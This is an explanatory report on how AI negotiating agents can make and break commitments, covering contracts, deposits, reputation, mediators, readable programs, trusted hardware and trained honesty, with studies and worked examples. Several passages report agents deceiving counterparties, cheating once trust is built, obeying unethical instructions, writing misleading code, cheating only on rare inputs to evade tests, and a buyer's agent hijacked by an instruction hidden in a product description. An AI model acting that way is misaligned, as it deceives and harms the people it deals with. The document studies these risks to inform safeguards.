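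Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of a model to negotiate, rewarding deception in only one. They would then check whether that copy misreports its work to users more often than the other. Until someone finds such an effect, the idea remains conjecture.

### How far agents already negotiate with each other

Few businesses yet let agents bargain with each other freely. Firms that Gradient Institute consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, and they tightly limited agents that dealt with outsiders. Small trials give agents more authority. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines whose agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, though staff could help with orders and restocking for a fee. Anthropic has similarly had an agent called Claudius run a shop.

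| Use | What the agent can do | Who is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Pactum, for Walmart | Negotiate with suppliers within set limits | People |
| HappyRobot, for freight operators | Negotiate rates and book carriers | Mostly people |
| Retail pricing systems | Change prices when rivals do | Rivals' pricing software, without negotiation |
| Advertising auctions | Set bids and divide a budget | Other bidding software |
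| Andon Labs' vending machines | Choose stock, prices and suppliers | Office staff as customers |

In advertising auctions, software already deals with software in milliseconds, but Gradient Institute notes that language-model agents do not yet do the bidding. The auction's rules also make bids binding, so bidders have little room to promise one thing and do another. Open-ended negotiation between two language-model agents that can both bind their principals has therefore mostly yet to happen.

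This problem may appear first with consumers' agents. People can give a personal agent such as OpenClaw broad authority without a compliance department's approval, and such agents have begun to contact companies' customer services, where they may encounter an agent with much narrower authority.

### When a principal promises and its agent decides

A principal may sincerely promise fair dealing and still have an agent that bargains dishonestly. A firm might accept a marketplace's rule against false claims and then tell its agent to get the lowest price. Whether the firm keeps its promise then depends on how the agent interprets that instruction during the negotiation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this the specification-execution gap and identifies it as the driver of deceptive bargaining.

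The agent may claim to have finished a job it has not done, or exaggerate how urgently it needs a shared resource. It may build trust and then cheat when the most is at stake, like the seller who steals the payment for the large order. It may also find and exploit a flaw in the other agent, which is easier if it is the more capable of the two. Gradient Institute bases this account on simulations, including one of trading and investment, which do not show how often the problem occurs in business.

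Human employees can also ignore company policy, but they usually pick up their employer's standards, whereas an agent has only those that its training or instructions supply. The firm may not even know that its agent has broken the policy.

Agents can also lose their own users money. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent whose user wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, but which negotiated the price down from $1,000 to $900 and bought it. In the same study, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers in evenly matched negotiations, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. These losses came from differences in skill, and binding promises would not have prevented them.

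### Is this just ordinary bluffing?

People bluff when they bargain. A buyer who would pay 400 may say her limit is 350, and an experienced seller expects the bluff. If AI agents only do the same, why should their bluffs cause more concern?

Custom allows some deception in negotiation. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under a comment to the rules, a statement about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily does not count as one. In common-law countries, someone who lies about an important fact to secure a deal, or makes a promise with no intention of keeping it, may be liable for fraud. Some American courts have also treated inventing a rival offer as fraud. Competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices, even if they are honest with each other.

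The objection therefore holds for an agent that understates what its principal would pay, but not for one that plans to keep a prepayment, denies agreed terms or invents another bidder. Even customarily tolerated tactics may do more harm when software uses them.

A human go-between may refuse to cheat even when told to. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that machine agents were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A principal may therefore find it easier to get a lie from an AI agent than from an employee.

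Shared models also add risk, because a lie that fools one agent can fool them all. Suppose 10,000 buyers each use an agent built on a different model, and a given lie has a 1% chance of fooling each agent. About 100 will fall for it. If the agents all use the same model and respond identically, there is a 99% chance that the lie fools none of them and a 1% chance that it fools all 10,000. The average number fooled is the same, but a liar can now test lies in private on its own copy of the model. If it tries 100 unrelated lies with a 1% chance each, the probability of finding at least one that works is about 63%. It can then use that lie on every buyer, and its failed attempts won't have damaged its reputation.

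Speed lets a cheating agent act before anyone can respond. An agent that closes one deal a minute completes 2,880 in the two days a marketplace might take to review the first complaint. The marketplace can pause the agent automatically, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that contested deals can be reversed only at human speed.

Proving fraud also usually requires showing what someone knew or intended. Soltes says agents' reasoning logs can resemble evidence of a guilty mind, but he asks whether responsibility belongs to the company using the agent, the maker of the model or the manager who chose it. He suggests that holding the manager responsible may be simplest, though if the manager had to check every decision, much of the benefit of automation would be lost. The victim may not be able to get the logs, because each organisation keeps its own records and may have no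 way to join them with the other side's. Without the logs, the victim cannot show whether the other agent lied, misread a term or followed an instruction that an attacker had inserted.

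## Contracts, deposits, sanctions and reputation as outside enforcement

An agent that weighs gains against losses will keep a promise if the expected penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. Let g be the deviation gain, P the penalty for a breach, and q the chance that someone detects the breach and imposes the penalty. The expected penalty is qP, so it deters the agent when qP ≥ g. The same condition applies whether the penalty is a court judgment, a lost deposit, a bad rating or the loss of a customer.

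At the dinner for five, g is 3.8. If the restaurant catches every diner who promises the cheap dish and orders the expensive one, a fine of 3.8 is enough. The fine must be at least 7.6 if it catches half of them, and at least 38 if it catches one in ten. An agent that has only 5 to lose cannot pay a fine larger than 5, so the restaurant would have to catch it at least 76% of the time.

Mistaken accusations raise the necessary fine further. Suppose the restaurant catches half of the cheats and wrongly fines one honest diner in ten. Cheating then adds only 40 percentage points to the chance of a fine, so the fine must be 3.8/0.4 = 9.5. An honest diner pays 0.95 per dinner on average and is left with 2.05, barely more than the 2 that everyone gets when nobody cooperates. The restaurant could share the fines among the other diners so that the group loses no money, but each diner would then profit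 from accusing the others falsely.

### Lost future dealings as a penalty

In the repeated dinner, where one breach makes everyone order the expensive dish for good, the penalty is the 1 that a cheat loses at every later dinner. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next dinner relative to the current one. It reflects both the chance that the next dinner will happen and the agent's patience. The losses are then worth δ/(1 − δ) today, and keeping the promise pays when

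δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3.8, or δ ≥ 3.8/4.8 ≈ 0.79.

If the others notice only half of all breaches, the losses must be worth at least 7.6, and the threshold rises to 7.6/8.6, or about 0.88.

The diners can punish a cheat without a court, but each of them also loses 1 per dinner by doing so. After a breach, all five would gain by forgiving the cheat and starting again, so the threat of punishment does little to deter an agent that expects forgiveness. The sanctioning agents in Diplomacy avoided this problem only because their designers had built them to punish breaches.

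Other means of enforcement rely on different parties to notice the breach and impose the cost.

| Means | Who notices a breach | Who imposes the cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | The partner | The partner, by ending cooperation | The agent leaves, or the partner forgives it |
| Contract backed by a court | The injured party, who must prove it | The court | Nobody can find the principal, or suing costs too much |
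| Deposit with a third party | The holder | The holder | The holder misjudges the case or favours one side |
| Deposit in blockchain code | The code, from the data it receives | The code | The data are false, or no data can settle the question |
| Mediator | The mediator, who sees which agents have joined | The mediator, by changing the other agents' moves | The mediator takes bribes or exploits what it sees |
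| Reputation | Earlier partners, who report it | Later partners, who refuse to deal | Partners report falsely, or the agent takes a new name |

### Contracts between learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested contracts on agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between the agents depending on what they do, and it takes effect if all of them accept it. The agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes the reward for each action.

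Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each agent therefore does better by 1 if it defects, whatever the other does. Under the proposed contract, an agent that defects pays the other 1.5. A lone defector now loses 1.5 instead of nothing, and cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. Both agents have reason to accept the contract, because without it they would both defect and each lose 2 instead of 1.

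The payment of 1.5 is more than the gain of 1, but it would no longer deter defection if the system caught fewer than two thirds of defections. In the experiments, the simulation detected every defection and transferred the reward automatically, so the agents could not break a contract. The results therefore show how agents behave under perfect enforcement, but they don't show how to provide it.

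The researchers also tested agents that could voluntarily give each other reward but could not commit to doing so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents did no better than agents without any transfers, while groups of two, four and eight agents with contracts reached the best joint result. This comparison isolates the effect of commitment better than the promise-breaking studies do, because both kinds of agent could transfer reward but only one could commit to it. But these agents were not language models and made no announcements, so the experiment did not test whether contracts reduce lying.

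In Cleanup, a harder game, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. A contract can pay the cleaner for each piece of waste cleared. With four or eight agents, the agents often failed to find good contracts through ordinary training, so the researchers had to let them practise under randomly chosen contracts first. The researchers also designed the types of contract for each game by hand.

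A contract can punish a breach only if someone can tell who committed it. Suppose the diners see the total bill but not the individual orders. A bill of 16 instead of 10 shows that one of them ordered the expensive dish, but not which one. To deter every diner, the contract would have to make all five worse off by 3.8 whenever the bill was 16. They would have to pay this money to an outsider, because payments among themselves would leave the group as a whole no worse off. The outsider would receive 19 in total, four fifths of it from innocent diners.

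Contracts can also divide the gains very unevenly. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a single proposer and a wide enough choice of contracts, the agents achieve the highest possible total in every equilibrium that does not rest on empty threats, but the proposer keeps the entire improvement. At the dinner, cooperation raises the total from 10 to 15. The proposer can charge each of the other four agents 1 to join, which leaves each of them with the 2 they would have had anyway and gives the proposer 7. If several agents may propose contracts, the best total is no longer guaranteed.

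### Deposits and the problem of proof

An agent that posts a deposit hands over the penalty in advance, so deposits work well for agents that own nothing else and might disappear after cheating. Taking a new name doesn't help such an agent, since the new name needs its own deposit.

In the prepaid order, the buyer pays 6 for goods that cost the seller 4 to supply. If a third party holds the 6 until the goods arrive, the seller gains 2 by delivering and nothing by keeping the goods. But the buyer can now take delivery, deny it and ask for its money back, so the third party has to find out whether the goods arrived.

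Suppose the holder rules on every order and is right with probability r. A seller expects to earn 6r − 4 if it delivers and 6(1 − r) if it doesn't, so delivering is more profitable only if r is above 5/6, or about 83%. A holder can easily be that accurate about whether a tracked parcel arrived, but it may not be when it has to judge whether a translation is competent or whether a seller used its "best efforts".

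A larger deposit cannot always make up for a holder who judges poorly. If the holder is right only 70% of the time, the seller would have to deposit a further 4 to make delivering no worse for the seller than cheating. Either choice would then lose the seller 1 on average. The holder would wrongly confiscate honest sellers' money so often that they would stay away.

A program on a blockchain can hold the deposit instead and pay it out by a fixed rule, so that no person can run off with it. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, most of whom work at blockchain organisations, describe in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) how such arrangements fail when real money is at stake. One weakness is that the program acts on whatever data it receives, so if an agent misreports the facts, the program will carry out the agreement based on false information.

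Sun and colleagues add that most of these systems rely on detecting and penalising violations, because proving each step correct in advance still takes substantial resources. They warn that penalties are inadequate when a rare violation brings a very large gain, and mention a $20 million loss from a lopsided commitment. A fixed deposit has the same weakness. In the prepaid order, the seller gains 4 by cheating, so a deposit of 4 deters cheating if the holder catches every breach. For an order ten times as large, the gain is 40 and the same deposit covers only a tenth. A marketplace must therefore raise the deposit with the size of the order, even for sellers with good records, to deter those who build a record before cheating on a large order.

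### Mediators

A mediator prevents a breach by acting for the agents. The diners could let a mediator order for them under a rule they all know in advance. If all five sign up, the mediator orders five cheap dishes. If anyone stays out, it orders the expensive dish for everyone who signed up. When the other four have signed up, a diner gets 3 by joining them and at most 2 by staying out. Signing up is also safe, because if someone else stays out, the mediator orders what the diner would have ordered anyway.

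The agents now depend on the mediator's honesty, so they need something to hold it to its rule. On a blockchain, whoever decides the order of transactions can see a pending trade and insert its own just ahead of it, at the other party's expense. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the auctioneer can raise the price by adding a fake bid just below the winner's. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to bribe mediators to misreport information, since no single agent would have the evidence to prove it.

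### Reputation when new names are cheap

The penalty in a reputation system is the business that a cheat loses. If a cheat can freely take a new name and others treat newcomers as well as established agents, that penalty is zero, even if somebody reports every breach. For example, a diner could cheat at a different table every night and get 6.8 each time.

The tables could charge 3.8 for each new name, which would cancel the gain from cheating. They could also make newcomers wait by ordering the expensive dish at a newcomer's first four dinners. Each of those dinners gives the newcomer 2 instead of 3, so a patient agent would lose 4 by starting again and gain only 3.8 by cheating. But every honest newcomer would also lose 4. Sun and colleagues do not expect identity checks to solve the problem.

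Fake praise gives a dishonest seller a good record, as operators on the ERC-8004 registries have shown. A false complaint hurts an honest seller as a mistaken fine would, and a buyer can threaten to file one unless it gets a refund. A platform that believes every complaint gives buyers this power, but demanding strong proof makes it miss more real breaches.

### How language models respond to four mechanisms

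*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one gets a bonus at the other's expense. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The models wrote the mediator and contract proposals themselves and voted on which to use.

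In the table, 0 is what the agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. In the first column of results, all six models are equally common. For the second, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common and the others less common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After higher earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
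| Reputation, with records of partners' partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Neighbouring rows' margins of error mostly overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but every mechanism did better than no mechanism. Copying the most profitable agents spread the cheats in the prepaid order, but in these simulations it spread the cooperative models once repetition, a mediator or a contract made cooperation profitable.

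In theory, every mechanism in the table can sustain full cooperation in these games. After each round with the same partner, there was a 0.8 chance of playing another. If players punish defection permanently, a chance of 0.625 is enough to sustain cooperation even in the trust game, the hardest of the four. The incentives were therefore strong enough, and the models fell short because of how they played. Tewolde and colleagues also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms, so agents that expect each other to defect can keep defecting.

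Reputation gave the weakest results, apparently because the models did not reward a good record. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. Cooperation under reputation also rose when future rounds became less likely, although theory predicts the opposite. More detail about past partners seemed to make the results worse. In principle, that detail separates an agent that cheated from one that refused to cooperate with a cheat, but the models appear to have used it poorly.

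Contracts raised total earnings, but the models did not share them equally. Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. The quality of the proposed contracts also varied by game. In the public-goods game, 94% would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, only 50% to 67% of most models' proposals would have done so.

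These scores come from favourable conditions. The contracts executed automatically, the records were accurate, and no agent could change its name. Reputation did poorly even without false reports and new identities, the two things most likely to undermine it in a real market.

### Trust scores that agents do not act on

Language models may recognise a bad partner and still fail to protect themselves. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues to settle, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent was a saboteur with the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. The other four were honest, and there was always at least one deal that all four could accept and pass without the saboteur's vote. Some of the honest agents were hard bargainers, which held out for more than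 their minimum.

After each negotiation, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness, and only these ratings carried over to the next. The researchers tried three rating methods, including one in which the model counted good and bad behaviour and a standard formula turned the counts into a score. By the fifth negotiation in the setting with two hard bargainers, agents rated the saboteur lowest at least 82.5% of the time under all three methods.

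The ratings alone did not reliably lead to more deals. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Where the ratings were real, it uses the formula-based scores.

| What the agents received | Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
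| Scores only | 45.5 | 35.5 | 53.0 | 45.0 |
| Scores and advice on using them | 50.5 | 68.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 |
| Random scores and the same advice | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |

The clearest improvement is Grok's 23-point rise with one hard bargainer, which required both real scores and advice. Better ratings do not explain the rise, because 66.0% of negotiations still succeeded when the researchers gave advised Grok agents the scores that other Grok agents had formed without advice. Gemini rated its partners at least as accurately as Grok overall but gained much less from the advice.

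Many negotiations failed by one vote. An honest agent proposed a deal that all four honest agents could accept, but a hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected it. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations and up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that its vote would decide the outcome.

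The study also shows why detection is not enough for enforcement. The agents were almost certain to detect the saboteur, but they could neither fine it nor remove it from the table, and refusing to make deals furthered its goal. The researchers had assigned the saboteur that goal and kept all identities fixed, so the results do not show whether trust scores would deter an agent that could choose between honesty and cheating, or one that could return under a new name.

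### When an agent's promise binds its principal

The law can penalize a broken promise if it treats the agent's promise as its principal's, because the principal usually has assets to lose. In July 2024, the UN's trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers contracts made with AI, "smart contracts" and transactions between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). The Model Law, published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025), is a template and has legal force only where a state enacts it.

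Under the Model Law, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. For example, they might agree that a purchase above 1,000 counts as the buyer's only after a person confirms it. Without such an agreement, the action belongs to the person "who uses the system for that purpose". If a firm uses an agent to sell goods and the agent promises delivery by Friday, the promise is the firm's. It is less clear whose promise it is if the firm deployed the agent only to answer questions.

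A principal cannot escape a contract just because its agent did something unexpected. But unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the counterparty may not rely on an action that the principal could not reasonably have expected if the counterparty knew or should have known this. Suppose a seller hides an instruction in a product description and the buyer's agent responds by paying ten times the normal price. The seller probably could not hold the buyer to the deal, because the seller caused the unexpected payment. An honest seller that receives a slightly generous offer has no reason to suspect a malfunction and can rely on the offer.

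*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a principal can be liable for an agent's words even without a broken contract. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. It replied that customers could apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, so Moffatt bought two full-price flights. Another page of the website correctly ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

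Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably trusted the answer and had no duty to check it against another page. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

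The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. It did not rule that the chatbot's answer was a contractual promise. A business whose own agent negotiates with another agent might find it harder than a grieving customer to show that its reliance was reasonable. The decision therefore gives limited support to the idea that companies must keep whatever their agents promise.

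Rules aimed more directly at agents are still being developed. In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted principles and model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are preparing terms for contracts between businesses (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the institute had not approved their May 2026 draft. Standard terms could be useful because the Model Law leaves so much for the parties to agree.

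Even where the principal is liable, compensation may be too small to deter deliberate cheating. Suppose a firm's agent gains $650 from each of 1,000 customers through a false promise. If one victim in ten sues and recovers the $650, the firm pays $65,000 and keeps $585,000. To remove the profit, a court or regulator would have to make the firm pay $6,500 for each successful claim, or make claiming so easy that nearly every victim claimed.

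## Commitments built into the agent, and the risks they bring

Contracts, deposits and reputation work only if somebody notices a breach and penalizes it. Monitoring and penalties would be unnecessary if a counterparty could tell in advance that an agent will keep its word. It might learn this from reading the agent's code, from hardware that certifies which program is running, or from evidence that training has made the agent honest with everyone.

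### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code before it acts. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise.

In the game used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Two players who submit Tennenholtz's program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form an equilibrium, even in a single game with no later punishment. The five diners could make the conditional promise they lacked by each submitting a program that orders the cheap dish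 if the other four programs are identical to it, and the expensive dish otherwise.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the solution is fragile. If two firms write the program separately and one adds a comment line, the two versions defect against each other even though they follow the same rule.

Programs can avoid this problem by examining what the other program does instead of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) study programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. One such program defects unless it finds a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate.

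Two copies of this program cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a system can prove "a proof of X would make X true", then it can prove X. Let X be "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of X existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make X true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so it can also prove X. The program is also safe against cheats, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will.

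The outcome depends heavily on what the program does when it finds no proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, matched it against a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Neither finds a proof within its limit, so each takes its default action. The original program defects and gets 5, and the other cooperates and gets 0.

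A program can also simulate the other program, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs do. In a design that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, a program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 19 on average. An opponent that always defects gets a payoff of 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, so it would do better to cooperate.

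With three players, each simulation would start 1.9 others on average, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. Simulating programs can then support any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to. Without shared random numbers, they can't support some of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

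### Can language models read each other's code?

Early attempts to use these ideas went badly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

Language models read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and was still right 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models probably do better, but a 12% error rate would be a serious problem if each error meant trusting a cheat.

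Readable code also gives agents a new way to deceive. In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and revised them after seeing the opponent's last version. Some agents had instructions to mislead opponents through their code where this helped. According to a judge model, only the agents with these instructions often wrote programs designed mainly to mislead. But these agents did not clearly outperform their opponents.

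### Why a neural network's weights reveal so little

The programs in these studies are short and contain explicit rules, but a language model's learned numbers, called weights, contain no line such as "if the order is above 10,000, keep the money". Anyone who has the weights can run the model and see what it does with one input. To know what it will do with every input, they would need a proof, and Cooper and colleagues note that proving properties of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

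Tests can miss an agent that cheats only in rare cases. For example, a seller's agent might deliver every order except those for one product code out of a million. A buyer that tries 10,000 codes at random would have a 1% chance of finding the one that triggers the theft.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player could make its program take any action without changing anything the other player observes, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as if neither could see anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect. Partial transparency therefore supports cooperation only if it would reveal a switch to cheating. Testing can reveal this unless the agent can tell a test from a real deal.

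Understanding an agent's code perfectly does not guarantee that the code controls what the agent does. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda gives the example of two robots that exchange source code and then each press a button. Unless someone verifies that the code controls the robot's hand, the code may print "cooperate" while the hand presses "defect".

### What trusted hardware proves

Trusted hardware can close part of that gap. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. It can issue an attestation, a signed certificate that identifies the program running inside. A counterparty can then check that this is the program it examined, rather than a replacement the principal secretly swapped in.

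Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, use such hardware to sell secrets. An inventor must show an idea to an investor to get paid, but an investor who has seen it can use it without paying. Their proposal, whose name combines the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with AI, works as follows:

1. The inventor gives the idea to an agent inside the sealed environment, and the investor gives another agent a maximum budget.
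2. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the hardware releases the idea to the investor and the money to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the hardware deletes the whole session.

Say an idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the investor could take the idea for free, the inventor would keep it secret and earn 40. In the sealed environment, the agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the investor pays 70 and keeps 30.

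To allow for imperfect hardware, the proposal can split the secret among several hardware providers, so that a certain number of them must collude to steal it. Stephenson and colleagues calculate how valuable a secret can be before the providers would gain by stealing it. Suppose each provider involved has an independent 50% chance of exposing the theft, and each loses 10 if it is exposed. A secret that one provider could steal alone is safe up to a value of 10. If three must collude, the limit rises to 210, because the theft stays hidden only one time in eight and they have to share the proceeds. An inventor with a more valuable secret should disclose only part of it.

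The attestation identifies the program, but it does not show how any neural network inside it will behave, and it cannot show that the inventor's data are true. Stephenson and colleagues, several of whom work at cryptocurrency firms, acknowledge that attackers may extract secrets through physical access to the machine or through side channels, such as patterns in a chip's timing or power use. The agents may also misjudge the idea or the price, though the investor's budget caps any overpayment and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low.

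Agents must also respond sensibly to the protection. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models act for inventors and answer an investor's question about an invention. They varied what the agent knew about its surroundings and used a judge model to score how much it disclosed.

| What the inventor's agent learned | Average disclosure (0 = nothing, 1 = everything) |
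|---|---|
| It is not in a sealed environment | 0.303 |
| It is in one, with no way to check | 0.445 |
| It is in one, and a check confirms this | 0.468 |
| It is in one, but the check fails | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than after the unsupported claim. A successful check had mixed effects, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.237 to 0.640 but lowering Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.569 to 0.163. No model was in a sealed environment, and the "check" was a tool that returned true or false. A model receives such a result only as text, which somebody could have forged, so ignoring it may be reasonable. The inventor would be safer verifying the attestation with ordinary software before giving the agent the secret.

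### Honesty as a trained disposition

If training made an agent reliably honest, it would need neither proofs nor penalties. Some developers publish honesty standards for their models. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models basically never to lie to or actively deceive anyone they interact with, even with white lies. It also asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec worded the rule against lying mainly as a duty to the user, so it covered counterparties less clearly.

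A published standard describes how the developer wants its models to behave, but they can fall short of it, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it misled suppliers in Andon Labs' vending tests.

A stranger also can't easily confirm that an agent has the disposition. The agent's own assurance is not evidence, since a dishonest agent would give the same one. An attestation could show which model and instructions the agent runs on, and that combination's record with other partners would then count as evidence. If it had kept its word in all of 3,000 similar deals, we could be 95% confident that it cheats in fewer than about 1 in 1,000. But the record would be weak evidence about a deal much larger than any it includes, and it would stop applying once the principal changed the instructions.

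An honest agent also risks exploitation. A seller that knows a buyer's agent never lies can ask the agent whether it could pay 400. The agent can protect its principal by declining to answer, but it has to decline whatever its limit is. If it said "no" when its limit was below 400 and kept silent only when it could pay that much, the seller could infer from its silence that it could pay 400.

The results for cooperative agents are similar. In the experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents told to avoid deceiving or exploiting others lost a moderate amount of their earnings to less scrupulous opponents. Unconditional cooperation fared worse in Glass's tournament. Each of the nine strategies was a plain-English rule for when to share a sum of money and when to take it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and applied them. The strategy that always shared came eighth, ahead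 only of the one that always took everything, and four of the nine strategies took everything from it. The winning strategy shared only with those that would share with it.

The ranking depends on which strategies took part, and the game tested generosity rather than honesty. An honest agent can still bargain hard. For example, it can truthfully tell the other diners that it will order the cheap dish only if they are all bound to do the same.

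### Lying about a commitment, and binding oneself to mislead

If commitments bring better terms, agents gain by pretending to have made them. An unsupported claim may be enough. Bottazzi and Park found that merely claiming the conversation was in a sealed environment raised average disclosure by almost half, and a dishonest investor's agent could make the same claim without using one. An agent might also show its counterparty a genuine commitment that covers one account, then cheat through another.

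A real commitment can serve a biased purpose too. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while the judge wants correct verdicts and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully.

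Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the innocent ones. Exactly half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| One that always finds the truth | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 70 |

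The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as a perfect investigation would produce, without making any false reports. The judge gets no more verdicts right than with no investigation. This works only because the prosecutor is bound to report the result truthfully. A prosecutor who could misreport would claim that the investigation incriminated every defendant, and the judge would ignore the claims and convict nobody.

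A seller's agent could do the same with a quality test. In the prepaid order, the buyer gains 4 if the goods are good and loses 6 if they are bad, so it needs to be at least 60% confident that they are good. If only 30 of 100 batches are good, the seller can commit to a test that passes those 30 and 20 of the bad ones. Exactly 60% of the passed batches are good, so the buyer pays for all 50, but its losses of 120 on the bad batches cancel its gains of 120 on the good ones.

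A buyer that knows how the test works holds no false belief, so this is not deception as defined here. It becomes deception if the seller hides how the test works and lets the buyer assume that a pass means good quality. The buyer's best defence is to choose its own test, but it may not know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who buys an elephant, thinking it is a forklift, after getting proof that it can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel.

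### Threats that become credible

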